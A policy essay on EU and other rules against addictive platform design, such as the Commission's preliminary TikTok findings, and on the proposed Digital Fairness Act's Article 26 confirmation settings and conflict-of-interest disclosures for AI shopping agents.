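The DSA addresses addictive design through general duties instead of a list of features. The largest platforms must assess the risks that their design and recommender systems create, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had failed at both. In its statement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission cites infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It also says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

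The Commission also concluded that TikTok's time-management tools do not seem to help users control their use, because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". It thought parental controls might not work well either, since parents need time and skill to set them up. Kentucky's lawsuit describes an internal experiment with a similar result, in which TikTok's 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use.

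In February the Commission suggested that one company disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. These changes would alter the service's basic design for all users. In November it proposed that companies in general need only let adults opt out. The two positions are compatible because the DSA requires more of the largest platforms than consumer law requires of every trader. But Domínguez de Olazábal has asked why similar practices elsewhere in the digital economy should escape equally clear rules.

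TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of parent company ByteDance's global turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

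The Commission added preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed on 6 November. It argues that the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when that is videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok can examine the evidence and contest the November findings.

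Isola (2026) found in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the evidence in TikTok's own risk report does not match its measures. TikTok uses "dispersion models" to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that are harmless once but may become a problem through repetition. The report doesn't say how much repetition TikTok tolerates. To support its rating of the remaining risk, TikTok cites how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether users are still shown a series of videos on the same theme.

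Isola similarly complains that TikTok measures the tools it offers users by how many people adopt them, not by what they achieve. The Commission's demand for "effective" breaks will mean little unless someone also decides what to measure.

### Britain and the United States

Unlike the EU proposal, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets a free trial turn into a paid subscription automatically. The business must send a reminder beforehand, and the customer then gets a new 14-day right to cancel. Customers who overlook the reminder would go on paying, whereas under Article 20 they would stop. Ending a subscription must also be straightforward, without unnecessary steps. The government has postponed these subscription rules until autumn 2026 at the earliest. It also plans to ban under-16s from social media, with legislation possible by the end of 2026 and the ban taking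 effect the following spring.

The United States has no general federal rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up. The FTC adopted one in 2024, known as "click to cancel", but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step in making it. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which the FTC used against Amazon over Prime, still requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a subscription, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Some states go further, such as California, which requires businesses to let customers who signed up online cancel online.

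State laws on feeds concentrate on children. California and New York have passed laws that bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Such a feed is roughly one that a recommender personalises from the minor's data. A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025, despite a First Amendment challenge. Courts have also begun to consider platform design in claims for damages. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a young woman known as K.G.M. and awarded $6 million, according to 张. Her lawyers had challenged the platforms' design, whereas earlier cases tended to concern what other users posted.

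### When an AI agent does the buying

All these rules were written for a person looking at a screen. An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps on someone's behalf, and it can search, compare and pay without the buyer seeing a checkout page. Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, summarises an argument the legal scholar Christoph Busch made while the Commission was still consulting on the Act. Busch warned that an Act designed around a human at every step would be outdated from the start.

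Article 26 is the Commission's answer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains that it would apply to any trader that offers consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. That includes a retailer's own assistant as well as an independent agent that buys from many shops. When people first use the agent, they must expressly choose one of these settings, and they can change it at any time:

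- **Always:** the user confirms every contract.
- **By criteria:** the user confirms only certain contracts, according to limits the user sets, such as a maximum price.
- **Never:** the agent buys without confirmation.

When the user has to confirm, the agent must first show the key information about the contract. If the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and obtain confirmation, even if the user's confirmation setting is "never".

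Suppose Maya asks her agent for waterproof walking boots in her size. It might find a pair at €85 or €120, and the shop might or might not pay the agent's provider for the sale. If she chooses to set criteria, she asks to confirm any purchase over €100.

| Maya's setting | €85, no payment to the provider | €120, no payment | €85, shop pays the provider €4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Agent shows the details and asks | Agent shows the details and asks | Agent discloses the payment and asks |
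| Over €100 | Agent buys | Agent shows the details and asks | Agent discloses the payment and asks |
| Never | Agent buys | Agent buys | Agent discloses the payment and asks |

Using an agent doesn't waive consumer rights, so Maya could still withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of delivery. With "never", that period is her only chance to reconsider, and she may not see the boots until she opens the box.

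A price cap applies to each purchase separately, so ten pairs of shoes at €90 each would all pass a €100 limit. A monthly spending limit would catch them, and Maya could add one if Article 26 lets users set criteria freely. People who overspend through many small purchases need a monthly limit more than a cap on single purchases.

### What the rule on paid agents would do

William Fry's lawyers read the rule on payments as a duty of loyalty written into a product specification. An agent funded by subscriptions could act alone within the user's instructions, while one that earns commissions or sells sponsored placements would have to stop and ask the user every time. This gives providers a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest, because an agent that keeps interrupting is less useful. It may also push independent agents towards monthly fees, which would suit frequent shoppers better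 than people who buy online twice a year.

The disclosure gives buyers information they could not easily find themselves, so it is more likely to work than an "Are you sure?" prompt. But if Maya's agent takes a commission on everything, she will see the notice on every order and soon stop reading it. As with cookie banners, the provider also designs the notice and earns money when she accepts. Article 10 would still apply to the notice.

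Retailers' own assistants are a harder case, because the proposal's explanatory recitals give a merchant's preference for certain products as an example of a conflict. So a shop's assistant that promotes the shop's own brand would have to ask the customer each time, whatever they had chosen.

### Whether an agent lengthens the pause or removes it

An agent can remove nearly every delay that remains in online shopping. Once Maya has typed one sentence, she doesn't have to compare boots or find her card. The definition in Article 3 also covers software that reorders household supplies without being asked, so the buyer doesn't have to type anything. This is purely a benefit for dishwasher tablets, but an agent that predicted which clothes someone wanted and bought them would complete the anticipatory loop without that person taking part.

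The same agent could handle a waiting period better than a shop would. Maya could tell it never to buy clothes on the day she asks, to look for a lower price while she waits, and to ask her the next morning whether she still wants them. It could also remind her that she already owns a similar pair. The delay would apply at every shop the agent uses, though she could still buy the boots herself. On the twelfth day after delivery, the agent could point out that the boots are still in their box and fill in the withdrawal form, so that she would only have to take them to the post office.

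Article 26 allows this but doesn't require it. The right to change the setting at any time protects people from getting stuck with an agent that buys too freely, but it also means that Maya could switch off her own hold at midnight while looking at the boots. A hold that took a day to lift would restrain her better, but it isn't clear that the rule would let a provider offer one. Lawmakers could settle this by letting people tighten a setting at once and choose in advance to delay any loosening.

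Article 26 does not cover financial services, even though share purchases are among those that buyers cannot reverse. An AI agent that bought shares for its user would therefore need other safeguards.

### Agents on the market, and who watches them

Products already offer settings much like those in Article 26. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, launched in ChatGPT in September 2025, asked buyers to confirm the order before paying. In November 2025 Amazon let its shopping assistant, Rufus, buy an item automatically once the price fell to the customer's target. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard announced in September 2025, a user who is present approves the exact basket and price, and a user who will be absent signs the conditions in advance.

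Shops may try to block other companies' agents. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, but a federal appeals court set it aside about three months before the Commission published its proposal. The court held, on the record before it, that the user directing the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under a federal law on computer misuse. If shops could shut out independent agents, customers would be left with the shops' own assistants, and shops have less reason than independent developers to make customers wait.

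There is little evidence on how well people supervise an agent that shops for them. The closest figures come from programming, where Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. The agent may have rarely asked to do anything wrong, or users may have stopped reading the requests, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which. A shopping trial could test this by having the agent occasionally propose a planted mistake, such as boots in the wrong size or at twice the usual price, and counting how many people notice in their first week and again after three months.
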